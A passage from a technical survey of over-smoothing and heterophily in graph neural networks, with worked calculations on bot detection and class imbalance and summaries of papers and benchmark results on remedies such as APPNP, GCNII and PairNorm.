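Keriven also averaged the features of papers in Cora and Citeseer. Papers on the same subject first drew together, which improved predictions, and after 500 steps they had collapsed towards a single point.

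### The remaining noise is shared

In the example with 2,000 accounts, every account averages nearly the same values by the fifth or sixth layer, so the remaining noise is nearly the same for all of them. A shift shared by all accounts does not change their order, and a classifier could allow for it by moving its threshold. But the z-score includes this shared noise as if it could push any single account across the threshold.

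Wang, Baranwal and Fountoulakis (2024) object in *Analysis of Corrected Graph Convolutions* that the earlier analysis treats nodes one at a time and ignores the correlations between them. At every layer, they subtract the pattern that would remain after endless averaging, which is constant apart from differences in degree. They prove for the same two-class model that, if the links are informative enough, each corrected layer cuts the number of errors by a constant factor until accuracy levels off, and that further layers do not lower it.

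On Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed, accuracy still fell with depth after the correction, but it levelled off much higher than without it. The bound on useful depth therefore comes from plain averaging, not from the information in the network. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* for linear networks with residual connections, which carry each node's earlier representation forward.

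### When the features are noisy, attention can be worse than averaging

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, derive the same factor for the gap and find that one layer divides the noise variance by a number proportional to the average degree. They then compare plain averaging with a form of attention that gives more weight to neighbours whose features have the same sign as the node's own.

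Attention helps when the features are clear but many links cross between classes, because it can pick out the right neighbours. If the features are noisy and the links are informative, the attention weights are unreliable, and plain averaging removes more noise. When Ma and colleagues added random noise to the features of the three citation networks, the attention network outperformed the GCN at low noise but did worse at high noise.

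### What the models leave out

Keriven, like Wu and colleagues, analyses linear networks on synthetic graphs with two equal classes. Wu and colleagues prove that adding a ReLU step after the averaging cannot lower the error in their model, partly because the classes differ in their means, which a linear classifier can use directly.

Classes can also differ even when their means are equal. Suppose an account is a bot if two features are both high or both low, and human if one is high and the other low. The two classes then have the same average for each feature. *Effects of Graph Convolutions in Multi-layer Networks* (2022) uses data of this kind and reports that averaging in the first layer severely hurts accuracy. Averaging in the last layer helps, because the earlier layers have already transformed the features so that a linear classifier can separate the classes.

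The least realistic assumption for account detection is that the classes are equal in size. In an example from *GraphSB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), links are five times as likely within a class (p = 0.5) as between classes (q = 0.1), but there are ten majority accounts for every minority account. As a result, two thirds of a minority account's neighbours belong to the majority, while only 2% of a majority account's neighbours belong to the minority.

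One layer multiplies the gap between two classes of any size by the sum of their homophily ratios minus one. Here that factor is 0.33 + 0.98 − 1, or about 0.31, compared with 0.67 for classes of equal size. After two layers, 10% of the gap is left instead of 44%. If those two layers average over 100 accounts, the noise also falls to a tenth, so the z-score doesn't improve, whereas with equal classes it would more than quadruple.

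In a single layer, the minority mean moves two thirds of the way to the majority mean, which hardly changes. So when bots are rare and almost all of a human's neighbours are human, the factor by which a layer multiplies the gap between the two means is close to the bots' own homophily ratio.

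## When do neighbours of another class make it worse?

With two equally large classes, averaging does the most damage when each account's neighbours are an even mixture of both. It does less damage when nearly all of an account's neighbours belong to the other class, as long as the rest of the account's class has similar neighbours. This is because each layer multiplies the gap between the class means by a factor, which was (p − q)/(p + q) in the random network with two equal classes. This factor equals 2h − 1, where h is the expected homophily ratio.

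### An even mixture removes the gap

If p = q, then h is 0.5 and the factor is 0, so one layer gives both classes the same mean, and no later layer can restore the difference. If p:q is 1:9, the factor is −0.8, and because it is negative, the class means swap places.

Suppose bots post eight times an hour and humans never post, and nine tenths of every account's neighbours belong to the other class. One layer of plain averaging without self-loops gives the bots a value of 0.8 and the humans 7.2. The gap of 6.4 is still 80% of the original, and a classifier trained on labelled accounts can learn that a low value now means "bot". A second layer makes the bots' value the higher one again, at 6.56 compared with 1.44 for the humans.

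Luan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Graph Neural Networks Help with Node Classification?*, named this the mid-homophily pitfall. They calculated the lowest error any classifier could reach in a two-class network where each node has five neighbours. With averaged features, the error was highest at medium homophily and lower when homophily was low or high. From medium to fairly high homophily, the raw features gave a lower error than the averaged ones, so a model that ignored the links would have done better.

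### How wide is the harmful band?

Averaging d neighbours also divides their independent noise by √d. The ratio of gap to noise therefore changes by a factor of |2h − 1| × √d, and averaging helps only if this exceeds 1:

d > 1/(2h − 1)² = (p + q)²/(p − q)²

Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved this condition in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* With 20 neighbours, averaging helps when |2h − 1| exceeds 1/√20, or 0.224, which means a homophily ratio h above about 0.61 or below about 0.39. Between those values, an account's own features are a better guide than the average of its neighbours.

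| Neighbours per account | Averaging hurts if the homophily ratio is between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 and 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.39 and 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.45 and 0.55 |

At a homophily ratio of 0.9 or 0.1, the condition is d > 1.56, so two neighbours are enough. (Ma and colleagues print 1.23, which doesn't match their formula.)

The band is wider if an account's own features are already informative. The formula assumes that every account has exactly the expected share of neighbours from its own class. In a random network that share varies. With 20 neighbours and h = 0.7, an account has 14 neighbours of its own class on average, but 12 or 16 would be common. This variation adds noise in proportion to the gap between the classes. If m is half the gap and σ² the variance of the original noise, the variance of the average is:

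(σ² + 4h(1 − h)m²)/d

If m = σ, a classifier using only the accounts' own features gets 84% right, and with 20 neighbours the harmful band runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. If m = 2σ, the same classifier gets 98% right and the band widens to about 0.27 to 0.73. Mixed neighbourhoods therefore do the most harm to accounts with clear features.

### What happens to a single account

The band applies to whole classes whose members all have a similar mixture of neighbours. If only one bot has unusual neighbours, the classifier still learns its rule from the other bots.

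Yan, Hashemi and colleagues (2022) work out in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* where one GCN layer moves an individual node, using a linear GCN and two classes. They place zero at the average of all nodes. If the bots' mean is μ, the humans' mean is then −ρμ, where ρ is the number of bots divided by the number of humans. According to their theorem, one layer multiplies the expected representation of a bot by:

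(((1 + ρ)h − ρ) × d × r + 1) / (d + 1)

Here h is the bot's homophily ratio and d is its number of neighbours. The relative degree r is the average of √((d + 1)/(dⱼ + 1)) over the neighbours j, where dⱼ is neighbour j's own number of neighbours, so r is above 1 if the bot has more links than its neighbours do. A factor of 1 leaves the bot where it was, 0 puts it at the network average, and a negative factor puts it on the humans' side of that average.

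The theorem has three cases:

| Homophily ratio h | Relative degree r | Factor | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ρ/(1 + ρ) | Any | At most 1/2, possibly negative | Lowers the factor |
| Above ρ/(1 + ρ) | At most 1/((1 + ρ)h − ρ) | Between 0 and 1 | No fixed direction |
| Above ρ/(1 + ρ) | Above 1/((1 + ρ)h − ρ) | Above 1 | Raises the factor |

For equal classes, the dividing line ρ/(1 + ρ) is 1/2. The bot moves away from the humans only in the bottom row, which requires a relative degree above 1. A hub with 99 links whose neighbours have three links each has a relative degree of 5. If 80% of those neighbours are in its own class, its factor is 2.98. An account with three links to accounts with 399 links each has a relative degree of 0.1, and its factor is 0.33 even if all three neighbours are in its own class. The relative degree comes from the GCN's degree weighting and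 drops out of the formula under plain averaging.

The theorem leaves out denoising, which can help accounts outside the bottom row, the only case Yan and colleagues regard as favourable. An account whose ten neighbours share its class and degree has a factor of exactly 1, but its noise falls to 30% of its original level, so it becomes easier to classify even though its average position does not change. The theorem predicts an account's average position, but accuracy also depends on the noise and on the positions of the other accounts.

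If the classes are equally large and all accounts have the same number of links, the factor simplifies to:

((2h − 1)d + 1) / (d + 1)

A bot with ten bot neighbours has a factor of 1. If its operator adds ten human neighbours, the factor drops to 1/21, or 0.05. With 11 human neighbours it is 0, because the bot's own value and those of its ten bot neighbours cancel those of the 11 humans. With 30 human neighbours, it drops to −19/41, or −0.46. The extra links also raise the bot's relative degree. If all 40 neighbours have only ten links each, the factor in a GCN falls further, to −0.92.

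Whether −0.46 is harmful depends on the other accounts. If the other bots are surrounded by bots and stay at 1, and the humans stay at −1, the classifier will put its threshold near 0 and label this bot human. Each additional human neighbour moves the bot further to the human side of the threshold, so an even mixture of neighbours is not the worst case for this bot. If instead every bot had ten bot and 30 human neighbours, and every human had the reverse, the bots would move to −0.46 and the humans to 0.46, and the classifier could learn that negative values indicate bots.

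### A rare class is erased, not flipped

A class can swap places with another only if both of them move. When bots are rare, the humans hardly do.

Take ρ = 0.1, or one bot for every ten humans. The network average is then close to the human mean, which lies at −0.1 if the bots' mean is 1. The same bot as before, with equal degrees throughout, ends up in these positions:

| The bot's neighbours | Homophily ratio | Factor, classes equal | Factor, one bot per ten humans |
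|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bots | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 bots, 10 humans | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 10 bots, 30 humans | 0.25 | −0.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 bots, 100 humans | 0.09 | −0.80 | 0.01 |
| *Human mean, for comparison* | | −1.00 | −0.10 |

With 30 human neighbours, the bot moves 73% of the way to the human mean in both networks. The two columns differ because the factors are measured from the network average, which is halfway between the classes in one network and close to the humans in the other.

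The networks behave very differently when bots link only to humans. If there are as many bots as humans, every human has only bot neighbours, so the classes swap places. With one bot per ten humans, only a tenth of a human's neighbours are bots. Ignoring self-loops, one layer moves the bots to −0.10 and the humans to 0.01. The classes have still swapped, but the gap between them is only 10% of its original size, so the bots are almost indistinguishable from the humans.

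With equal degrees, the theorem's term (1 + ρ)h − ρ equals the sum of the two classes' homophily ratios minus one, the familiar gap factor, whatever the class sizes. It is 0 when h = ρ/(1 + ρ), the bots' share of all accounts. The worst neighbourhood therefore has the same mix of bots and humans as the whole network, which is an even mix only if the classes are equally large. With one bot per ten humans, the worst homophily ratio for the bots is about 0.09.

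With 20 neighbours, averaging helps only if the factor is above 0.224 or below −0.224. For ρ = 0.1, the factor cannot fall below −0.1, so the bots need a homophily ratio of at least 0.29 to benefit. Bots that link only to humans would each need more than 100 neighbours (1/ρ²) before averaging helped.

Fraudsters are often rarer than that. *NAAST-GNN* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four datasets in which between 3.0% and 14.5% of the nodes are anomalous. The rate is 3.0% in the friendship network T-Social, where the same calculation gives more than 1,000 neighbours, but accounts have only about 25 on average. So the finding that full heterophily is harmless doesn't carry over to rare classes.

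### How deep layers create heterophily

Yan and colleagues extend their theorem to explain why accuracy also falls with depth in homophilous networks. After the first layer, a neighbour's effect depends on the direction of its current representation rather than directly on its true class. They define effective homophily as the probability that a neighbour's representation points in the same direction as the node's own, and show that it replaces the homophily ratio in the formula for deeper layers.

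In the early layers of a homophilous network, most nodes benefit from their neighbours. A minority with mixed neighbourhoods or low relative degree drift towards the other class, and some eventually cross over. The neighbours of those that cross over then average in values that appear to come from the other class. This lowers the neighbours' effective homophily, so they start to drift too. Yan and colleagues call the result "pseudo-heterophily".

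For example, a human with ten human neighbours has a factor of 1. Suppose earlier layers have moved four of those neighbours to the bots' side of zero, at the same distance from it. The effective homophily is now 0.6, and the next factor is (0.2 × 10 + 1)/11, or 0.27. If six have moved, the factor is −0.09 and the human moves to the bots' side too, although none of the links has changed.

To test this, Yan and colleagues grouped the papers in Citeseer by their number of links. While effective homophily was high, a GCN classified well-connected papers more accurately than others, as the theorem predicts. This pattern changed in deeper networks, once effective homophily had fallen. Overall accuracy fell from 76.5% with two layers to 64.3% with four and 24.2% with eight.

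This account explains how class mixing can spread from a few nodes to many, but not why representations converge. Deep GCNs are also hard to train, which causes part of the drop at eight layers. In a two-layer detector, errors from the first layer can affect neighbours only once.

### The pattern of neighbours matters more than the ratio

Nodes can be easy to classify even when no edge joins two of the same class. In a simple example from Ma and colleagues, blue nodes have the feature 0, orange nodes have the feature 1, and every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Averaging over neighbours without self-loops gives every blue node the value 1 and every orange node the value 0. Each further layer swaps the values again, so the classes stay perfectly separated at any depth.

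Self-loops can erase the difference between a bot and a human. If the two accounts are linked only to each other and each includes its own value in the average, both end up at the midpoint after one layer.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica describe a bipartite graph where every node has the same features, so the features alone can't distinguish the classes. A layer that sums the neighbours' features still classifies every node correctly, because the sum depends on the number of neighbours, which differs between the classes. For example, if every node had a single feature equal to 1, and each bot linked to 50 humans and each human to two bots, the sums would be 50 for bots and 2 for humans. An MLP or a layer that averages the neighbours' features could do no better than chance.

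Their opposite example is a highly homophilous graph that a shallow network cannot classify. A node's class depends on whether it is more than five steps away from one particular node. Almost all linked pairs of nodes share a class, but a network with two or three layers never receives the information that determines a node's class.

Ma and colleagues explain such cases by the distribution of classes among a node's neighbours. A GCN can do well if nodes of the same class have similar distributions and nodes of different classes have different ones. They tested this by adding links to Cora between papers on different subjects. A paper's subject determined which subjects its new neighbours came from. Papers on one subject, for example, gained neighbours only from two others. As the homophily ratio fell from 0.81, accuracy first fell and then recovered. At a ratio of 0.25 it reached 86%, higher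 than on the original network.

They then added some of the links at random instead of following the recipes. Among networks with the same ratio of 0.25, those with more random links had lower accuracy, so the ratio cannot explain these differences. With entirely random links, accuracy never recovered.

Luan and colleagues object that Ma and colleagues' argument concentrates on whether nodes of the same class end up close together. Luan and colleagues give an example in which two blue nodes each have one orange, one yellow and one green neighbour, so averaging gives them the same representation. But a green node with the same three kinds of neighbours also gets that representation, so it can't be told apart from the blue ones. The objection applies to the formal proof, which bounds only the distance between nodes of the same class. Ma and colleagues also say that different classes need distinguishable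 neighbourhoods, and their experiment with random links tests this.

The two conditions also show why a rare class is hard to detect. If 10% of a bot's neighbours and 1% of a human's neighbours are bots, the two distributions are (0.10, 0.90) and (0.01, 0.99). Ma and colleagues compare distributions by cosine similarity, which is 0.995 here, close to the value of 1 for identical proportions. Guo and colleagues report both kinds of failure in fraud data. On YelpChi, the neighbourhoods of fraudulent and genuine reviews overlap heavily. In T-Finance, a network of transactions between accounts, the main problem is that accounts of the same class have very different neighbourhoods.

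Results on existing benchmarks fit this explanation, though one of the best-known examples, Squirrel, is unreliable. Actor, a network of film actors, and Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, both have an average node homophily of 0.22. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the GCN scored 27.3% on Actor, compared with 36.5% for the MLP, and 53.4% on Squirrel, compared with 28.8% for the MLP. Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025) point out in *Limits of message passing for node classification* that Squirrel contains duplicate nodes and that information leaks from its training data into its test data, so the synthetic versions of Cora are better evidence. In their later handbook, Luan and colleagues divide heterophilous benchmarks into benign, malignant and ambiguous ones, and consider only the last two a real test for new models.

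### Measures that go beyond the ratio

For two classes, adjusted homophily equals the factor by which one layer of plain averaging multiplies the gap between the class means. This is exact if each class's homophily ratio is calculated from all its links together. In the network of 1,000 accounts whose 50 bots linked only to humans, adjusted homophily was −0.05, so one layer would shrink the gap to 5% of its size and reverse its sign. The condition for averaging to help can therefore be written as |adjusted homophily| × √d > 1.

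Adjusted homophily alone cannot predict whether the links will help, because it does not account for the number of neighbours or the quality of their features. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) therefore uses it only to describe a graph's structure, not to measure how informative or reliable the neighbours' features are.

Label informativeness is the share of the uncertainty about a node's class that disappears when a neighbour's class is known. For two equal classes, it is 1 if the homophily ratio is 0 or 1, because the neighbour's class then determines the node's. It falls to 0.53 at ratios of 0.1 and 0.9, to 0.04 at 0.39 and 0.61, and to 0 at 0.5. It therefore identifies the middle band, which the plain ratio does not. If one account in 11 is a bot and the bots link only to humans, label informativeness is 0.03.

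*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) recommends label informativeness for judging how much a graph's structure helps, and adjusted homophily for comparing datasets. It also warns that a single number for a whole graph can hide a mix of homophilous and heterophilous neighbourhoods.

Rubin and colleagues extend the analysis to several layers with a measure they call higher-order homophily. If all nodes have the same number of links, it is the probability that a random walk of a given length ends in the class where it started. They prove that the average strength of the class signal in a linear GCN with K layers depends on walks of 2K steps. With two equal classes and a homophily ratio of 0.5, a two-step walk ends in its original class half the time. At a ratio of either 0.9 or 0.1, it does so 82% of the time, because two steps to the opposite class lead back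 to the original one. Rubin and colleagues also prove that the measure is highest in networks made up of separate clusters, each either of a single class or bipartite with one class on each side.

They also derive a test for individual nodes, which compares a node's sensitivity to the class signal with its sensitivity to noise. In their experiments, it correctly predicted for 80–90% of nodes whether a GCN would beat a neural network that ignores links. They define sensitivity to the signal as how strongly a node's representation responds when the mean of a class changes. However, if a bot and a human each have ten bot and ten human neighbours, both respond strongly, but averaging over those neighbours gives them the same expected representation. Low sensitivity to the signal therefore shows that averaging will fail, but high sensitivity doesn't guarantee that the classes can be told apart.

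### Is the information lost or misread?

A network may misclassify a heterophilous account because averaging has destroyed its class signal, or because the classifier's boundary was fitted to accounts with more typical neighbours. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tried to separate these explanations in a preregistered study, *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*. They trained six graph models and an MLP on five datasets, 30 times each, and grouped the nodes by their individual homophily ratios.

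On the two homophilous citation networks, every model did worse on the least homophilous nodes than on the full test set. The MLP's performance dropped the least, and it beat all the graph models on those nodes. If these nodes were hard to classify because they are rare, homophilous nodes should be hard to classify in heterophilous networks, where they are rare. Ness and colleagues found no clear sign of this on three heterophilous datasets, and on one of them every model did better on the homophilous nodes. When they rewired links at random, the accuracy of a GCN and GraphSAGE rose with node homophily, even where homophilous nodes were rare.

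The bipartite examples don't contradict this, because they require every node in a class to have the same kind of neighbours. Real heterophilous networks may rarely be so regular.

Ness and colleagues tested whether the class signal survived the averaging by freezing the graph layers and retraining only the final linear layer, giving more weight to the groups with the highest error. They compared the improvement with what they got from retraining the whole model in the same way. Retraining had a significant effect in 17 combinations of model and dataset. Retraining the final layer alone achieved more than 70% of the full improvement in eight of these, and retraining all the layers that do not use the graph did so in 13.

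So the information was often still there, but the classifier used it wrongly. The bot with 30 human neighbours shows how this can happen. Its value of −0.46 is still some distance from the humans at −1, but it falls on the human side of a boundary at 0, which suits bots with typical neighbours. Moving the boundary below −0.46 would catch this bot but might also flag humans who have a few bot neighbours. Ness and colleagues saw the same trade-off, as better results on the unusual nodes often came with worse results on the rest. They also used the true labels to decide which nodes were unusual, and a working detector would not have those labels. None of their datasets contains bots or fraudsters.

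## Can the convergence be prevented, and does preventing it raise accuracy?

Several methods prevent node representations from converging, even in networks with 64 layers or more. They seldom make a deep network much more accurate than a good two-layer one, and researchers disagree about why deep networks fail without them.

### Returning part of the starting value

After enough averaging, an account's value no longer depends on where in the network the account sits, apart from its degree. One fix is to give each account back part of its own starting value at every layer. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, took this idea from PageRank, which ranks web pages by following an imaginary reader from link to link. In the personalised version, the reader sometimes jumps back to the page where the walk began. Their model, APPNP, first runs an MLP on each account's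 features to get a table of preliminary class scores, Z₀. It then repeats this step:

Z′ = (1 − α) Ã Z + α Z₀

The teleport probability α is the share of each new value that comes from the account's own preliminary score. The propagation steps have no trainable weights, so the model can use information from distant accounts without adding parameters. Training still passes the error back through all the steps to adjust the MLP.

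In the line of three accounts, where plain averaging halves the gap between A and C in every layer, α = 0.1 makes each new gap 0.45 times the old one plus 0.1. It goes from 1 to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.26, and settles at 0.18. More generally, a pattern with eigenvalue μ settles at this fraction of its original size:

α / (1 − (1 − α)μ)

The fraction is above zero for every pattern, so the representations never fully converge.

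Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, combined this step with trained weights in every layer. Their model is GCNII:

H′ = σ( ((1 − α) Ã H + α H₀) × ((1 − β) I + β W) )

The term α H₀ is the initial residual. H₀ holds either the raw features or a smaller table computed from them, and α is usually 0.1 or 0.2. The second bracket is the identity mapping, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. In layer ℓ, β equals log(c/ℓ + 1) for some constant c, so it shrinks with depth. With c = 0.5, β is 0.41 in the first layer and 0.008 in the 64th, so late layers hardly recombine the features.

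Chen and colleagues justify the identity mapping partly by Oono and Suzuki's bound, in which each layer multiplies the distance from full collapse by at most sλ. Weights close to the identity keep s close to 1, so they stop shrinking that distance. Averaging still shrinks it because λ is below 1, and only the initial residual counteracts that.

GCNII is also more flexible than APPNP, which always gives positive weight to neighbours at every distance. Chen and colleagues prove that a GCNII with K layers can give any weight, positive or negative, to the average over each number of steps up to K. This could matter under heterophily, where subtracting the neighbours' average may be useful. The flexibility comes from the trained weights. *Clenshaw Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows that without them and the activation function, GCNII only finds a compromise between smoothing the features and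 leaving them unchanged, which assumes homophily.

### PageRank propagation weakens denoising too

Wu and colleagues applied their two-class random network to APPNP. After unlimited steps, the gap between the class means is this fraction of the original:

(p + q) / (p + q(2 − α)/α)

For the network of 2,000 accounts where p is three times q, the fraction is 0.18 when α = 0.1. Plain averaging would reduce it to zero.

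But the noise also falls less than it does with plain averaging. An account's own starting value always keeps a weight of at least α = 0.1, so the standard deviation of the noise cannot drop below 10% of its original size. Plain averaging can bring it down to about 2%. In this network, APPNP with unlimited steps would have a z-score of about 0.41, or 66% accuracy. That is better than the 60% from the raw features, but worse than the 76% from three layers of plain averaging.

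Wu and colleagues saw the same trade-off in experiments on synthetic networks. As they added layers, APPNP lost less accuracy than plain averaging did, but its best accuracy was lower than plain averaging's when the network was larger or the classes formed tighter communities. They conclude that an initial residual does not by itself guarantee better accuracy.

In a heterophilous network, where most neighbours belong to the other class, μ is negative. The formula then implies that, after many steps, the gap settles below α times its original size while the noise stays at or above α times its own, so the ratio of gap to noise is worse than in the raw features. With two equal classes, a homophily ratio of 0.1 and α = 0.1, 5.8% of the gap remains, along with at least 10% of the noise. A single layer of plain averaging over 20 neighbours would have improved the ratio by a factor of about 3.6.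 APPNP therefore keeps the accounts' scores from converging but does worse than a classifier that ignores the links, because the damage comes from class mixing, which APPNP was not designed to prevent. The calculation treats each account's preliminary score as one noisy number, so it is only a rough guide to a trained model.

### Rescaling, dropping links and gating

PairNorm, by Zhao and Akoglu, adjusts the representations after each layer. It subtracts the average representation h̄ of all accounts, then multiplies everything by a common factor so that the average squared length equals a chosen constant s²:

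hᵢ ← hᵢ − h̄

hᵢ ← s × hᵢ / √(average of ‖hⱼ‖² over all accounts)

In the line of three, using PairNorm with s = 1 and no weights or activations, the values settle at about (1.22, 0, −1.22) as layers are added. The accounts remain distinct, but almost all the information in their starting features is lost, because every feature ends as this pattern or its mirror image unless A and C start out equal. This is still rank collapse, with a different surviving pattern. In a larger network, PairNorm removes the constant pattern and magnifies the one that fades most slowly after it. For the two groups of ten accounts, that pattern is the difference between the groups, which helps only if one group holds the bots and the other the humans.

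DropEdge removes a random share of the links at each training step and runs the ordinary layer on the rest:

H′ = σ(Ã_drop H W)

Randomly removing each link in the line of three half the time makes the gap between A and C shrink by a quarter in an average layer instead of by half, which only delays the convergence. The removal happens only during training, so the finished network averages over all the links when it classifies an account. Random removal also doesn't change the mix of neighbours. A bot with 10 bot and 30 human neighbours still has, on average, three humans for every bot.

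Gradient gating, or G², lets each account stop updating at its own time. A second graph layer computes a score t for every account, separately for each feature. The gate τ depends on how much an account's score differs from its neighbours' scores:

τᵢ = tanh( Σⱼ |tⱼ − tᵢ|ᵖ )

hᵢ′ = (1 − τᵢ) hᵢ + τᵢ × (the ordinary layer's output for i)

The function tanh turns any positive sum into a number between 0 and 1. With p = 1, differences that add up to 2 open the gate to 0.96, and differences that add up to 0.1 open it only to 0.10. An account therefore stops changing when its score gets close to its neighbours' scores. But a bot surrounded by very different humans has a wide-open gate in the first layer and takes in nearly the full average, unless the learned scores hide the difference.

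### Residual connections with batch normalisation

An ordinary residual connection adds the previous layer's representation to the new one:

H′ = H + σ(Ã H W)

Chen and colleagues point out that this only slows the convergence. In the line of three nodes, without weights or activations, the gap between A and C relative to the size of the values shrinks by a quarter per layer, so 5.6% of it is left after ten layers.

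Batch normalisation, another standard deep learning technique, subtracts each feature's average over all accounts and divides by the feature's standard deviation, so no feature can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. Kormann and colleagues cite a proof by Scholkemper and colleagues that a GCN with both techniques does not over-smooth.

Rusch and colleagues compared several remedies by passing features through deep networks on three graphs and tracking the Dirichlet energy. It fell exponentially to zero with DropEdge and with ordinary residual connections, and stayed roughly constant with PairNorm, GCNII and G². But a network with constant energy does not necessarily classify well. They also trained a GCN on Cora with a bias, a trained constant that each layer adds to every node's representation. The bias kept the energy constant, but accuracy fell with depth about as much as without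 it.

The GCN's degree weighting helps to explain this result. If every account in the line of three has the value 1, one GCN step turns the values into 0.91, 1.15 and 0.91. A bias adds the same number to every account at each layer, and the weighting in the next layer then makes these equal numbers unequal. The energy can therefore stay above zero even when the nodes' own features no longer have any influence.

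### From 2 to 64 layers on seven datasets

If convergence is what limits deep networks, a deep network that avoids it should be more accurate than a shallow one. Kormann and colleagues tested this with a plain GCN, a GCN with PairNorm, GCNII and G². They used four citation graphs, two graphs of Amazon products bought together (Photo and Computers) and the heterophilous Roman-Empire graph, in which the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article and the task is to predict each word's part of speech. They tuned the settings separately at every depth and averaged the results over repeated runs.

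| Dataset | GCN, 2 layers | GCN, 64 layers | GCNII, 2 layers | GCNII, 64 layers | GCNII at its best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1% | 31.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.3% (2 and 64 layers) |
| Citeseer | 75.5% | 18.1% | 76.0% | 77.6% | 77.6% (64 layers) |
| PubMed | 87.7% | 40.5% | 88.3% | 88.6% | 88.6% (64 layers) |
| ogbn-arxiv | 55.7% | 7.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 58.5% (4 layers) |
| Photo | 86.0% | 25.9% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 86.9% (2 layers) |
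| Computers | 77.7% | 10.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 81.5% (2 layers) |
| Roman-Empire | 41.5% | 14.6% | 56.9% | 58.0% | 65.1% (4 layers) |

At 64 layers, GCNII was within two points of its two-layer accuracy on all seven datasets, while the plain GCN lost between 27 and 67 points. But GCNII's best depth beat two layers by more than two points only on Roman-Empire. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had originally reported that its accuracy improves consistently with depth.

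The other remedies were less reliable. On Cora, PairNorm lowered the GCN's accuracy from 77.1% to 69.6% with two layers, and with 64 layers its 38.5% was only slightly better than the plain GCN's 31.9%. On ogbn-arxiv, PairNorm was the best of the three models, with 61.0% at eight layers, but Kormann and colleagues give no result for G² on that dataset. G² stayed between 72.8% and 75.6% at all depths on Cora. On PubMed it fell from 87.6% to 63.2%, and results varied so much between runs that some runs had probably failed to train. GCNII's average on Cora dipped similarly, to 67.3% at 32 layers, before recovering at 64.

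Depth appeared to help only on Roman-Empire, where GCNII gained eight points between two and four layers while the GCN lost 14. Most of the benefit can come from preserving a node's own features, since GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from the summary of its neighbours, reached 64.6% on the same data with two layers and no remedy. GCNII also led the GCN by 15 points at two layers. Repeated averaging has barely begun at that depth, so the initial residual is probably protecting the words from class mixing and not from over-smoothing.

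Kormann and colleagues conclude that over-smoothing has negligible relevance on these datasets, but their results support a narrower claim. Where GCNII does no better at 64 layers than at two, distant nodes add little that this model can use, so preventing convergence cannot raise accuracy. The plain GCN's accuracy losses still need an explanation. The experiments also leave open whether other tasks need depth, since researchers had developed most of the remedies on three of these citation networks.

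### Explanation 1: distant neighbours carry no useful information

A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose features can affect its final representation, and in a network with L layers it extends L steps. Kormann and colleagues suspect that accuracy often falls because this field fills with nodes that are irrelevant to the label. In a citation network, for example, if a paper's own words and direct citations are enough to identify its subject, papers eight steps away mainly dilute that evidence.

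They support this by comparing when accuracy dropped with when MAD did, a measure based on the angles between representations. On Cora, both dropped together at eight layers, which fits over-smoothing. On Roman-Empire and Photo, accuracy dropped first, while the representations were still far apart.

That order does not single out distant neighbours. Averaging can also lower accuracy long before the representations converge, as in the network of 2,000 accounts, where the z-score falls from the fourth layer on. In a heterophilous network like Roman-Empire, mixing with direct neighbours of other classes can lower accuracy even sooner. Kormann and colleagues did not measure how much information about the label lies at each distance, and call for statistics that would.

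Dilution also fits poorly with the most extreme results. On Cora, the GCN scored 31.9% at 16, 32 and 64 layers with no variation between runs, which is what a network that gives every paper the same label would produce. Dilution by useless neighbours should make predictions worse, but a network that ignores its input has probably failed to train. Kormann and colleagues used a single learning rate on Cora and ended training when results stopped improving, so their search may also have missed settings that suit deep networks.

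### Explanation 2: the weights and activations shrink everything to zero

In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute the convergence to the weights and ReLU in each layer rather than to averaging over neighbours. They switched off parts of each layer in untrained 128-layer GCNs and GATs and measured how similar the representations became. In networks with weights and ReLU, the representations converged exponentially, at a similar rate with or without averaging. Without averaging, such a network is an MLP. With averaging alone, the representations converged much more slowly.

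The cause lies in the starting weights. Graph software commonly uses Glorot initialisation, which keeps the size of a representation roughly constant through a layer without an activation. ReLU then replaces about half the values with zero, so the average squared length halves in every layer. After 128 layers, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of it remains. Park and colleagues call this shrinkage zero-collapsing. They saw a much slower decline with He initialisation, which doubles the variance of the weights to compensate. Zero-collapsing is an old problem in MLPs, where it makes the gradients used to adjust the weights too small to be useful.

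This experiment confirms Roth and Liebig's suspicion that many published curves of vanishing energy show shrinking values rather than smoothing. It doesn't show that averaging is harmless, because all three of Park and colleagues' measures depend on the size of the representations, while rank collapse concerns differences relative to that size.

Park and colleagues then trained GCNs on eight datasets with residual connections, batch normalisation, both or neither. The depth ranged from 1 to 1,024 layers, except on two large datasets where memory limited it to 64 and 512. With both techniques, accuracy stayed stable as the networks got deeper, and more consistently than with DropEdge or PairNorm. Techniques that fix vanishing gradients in other networks can therefore also prevent deep GCNs from losing accuracy. But batch normalisation also subtracts each feature's average over all nodes, which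 removes the pattern that averaging favours when all nodes have the same degree. Its success could therefore come from fixing vanishing gradients, preventing over-smoothing, or both.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave every node the same features to imitate a network that has already over-smoothed. An MLP and a GAT could not learn, but GCNs reached at least 91.3% of their normal accuracy on all five datasets tested. On Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages, GCNs were more accurate than with the real features. The researchers infer that a GCN can recover from over-smoothing.

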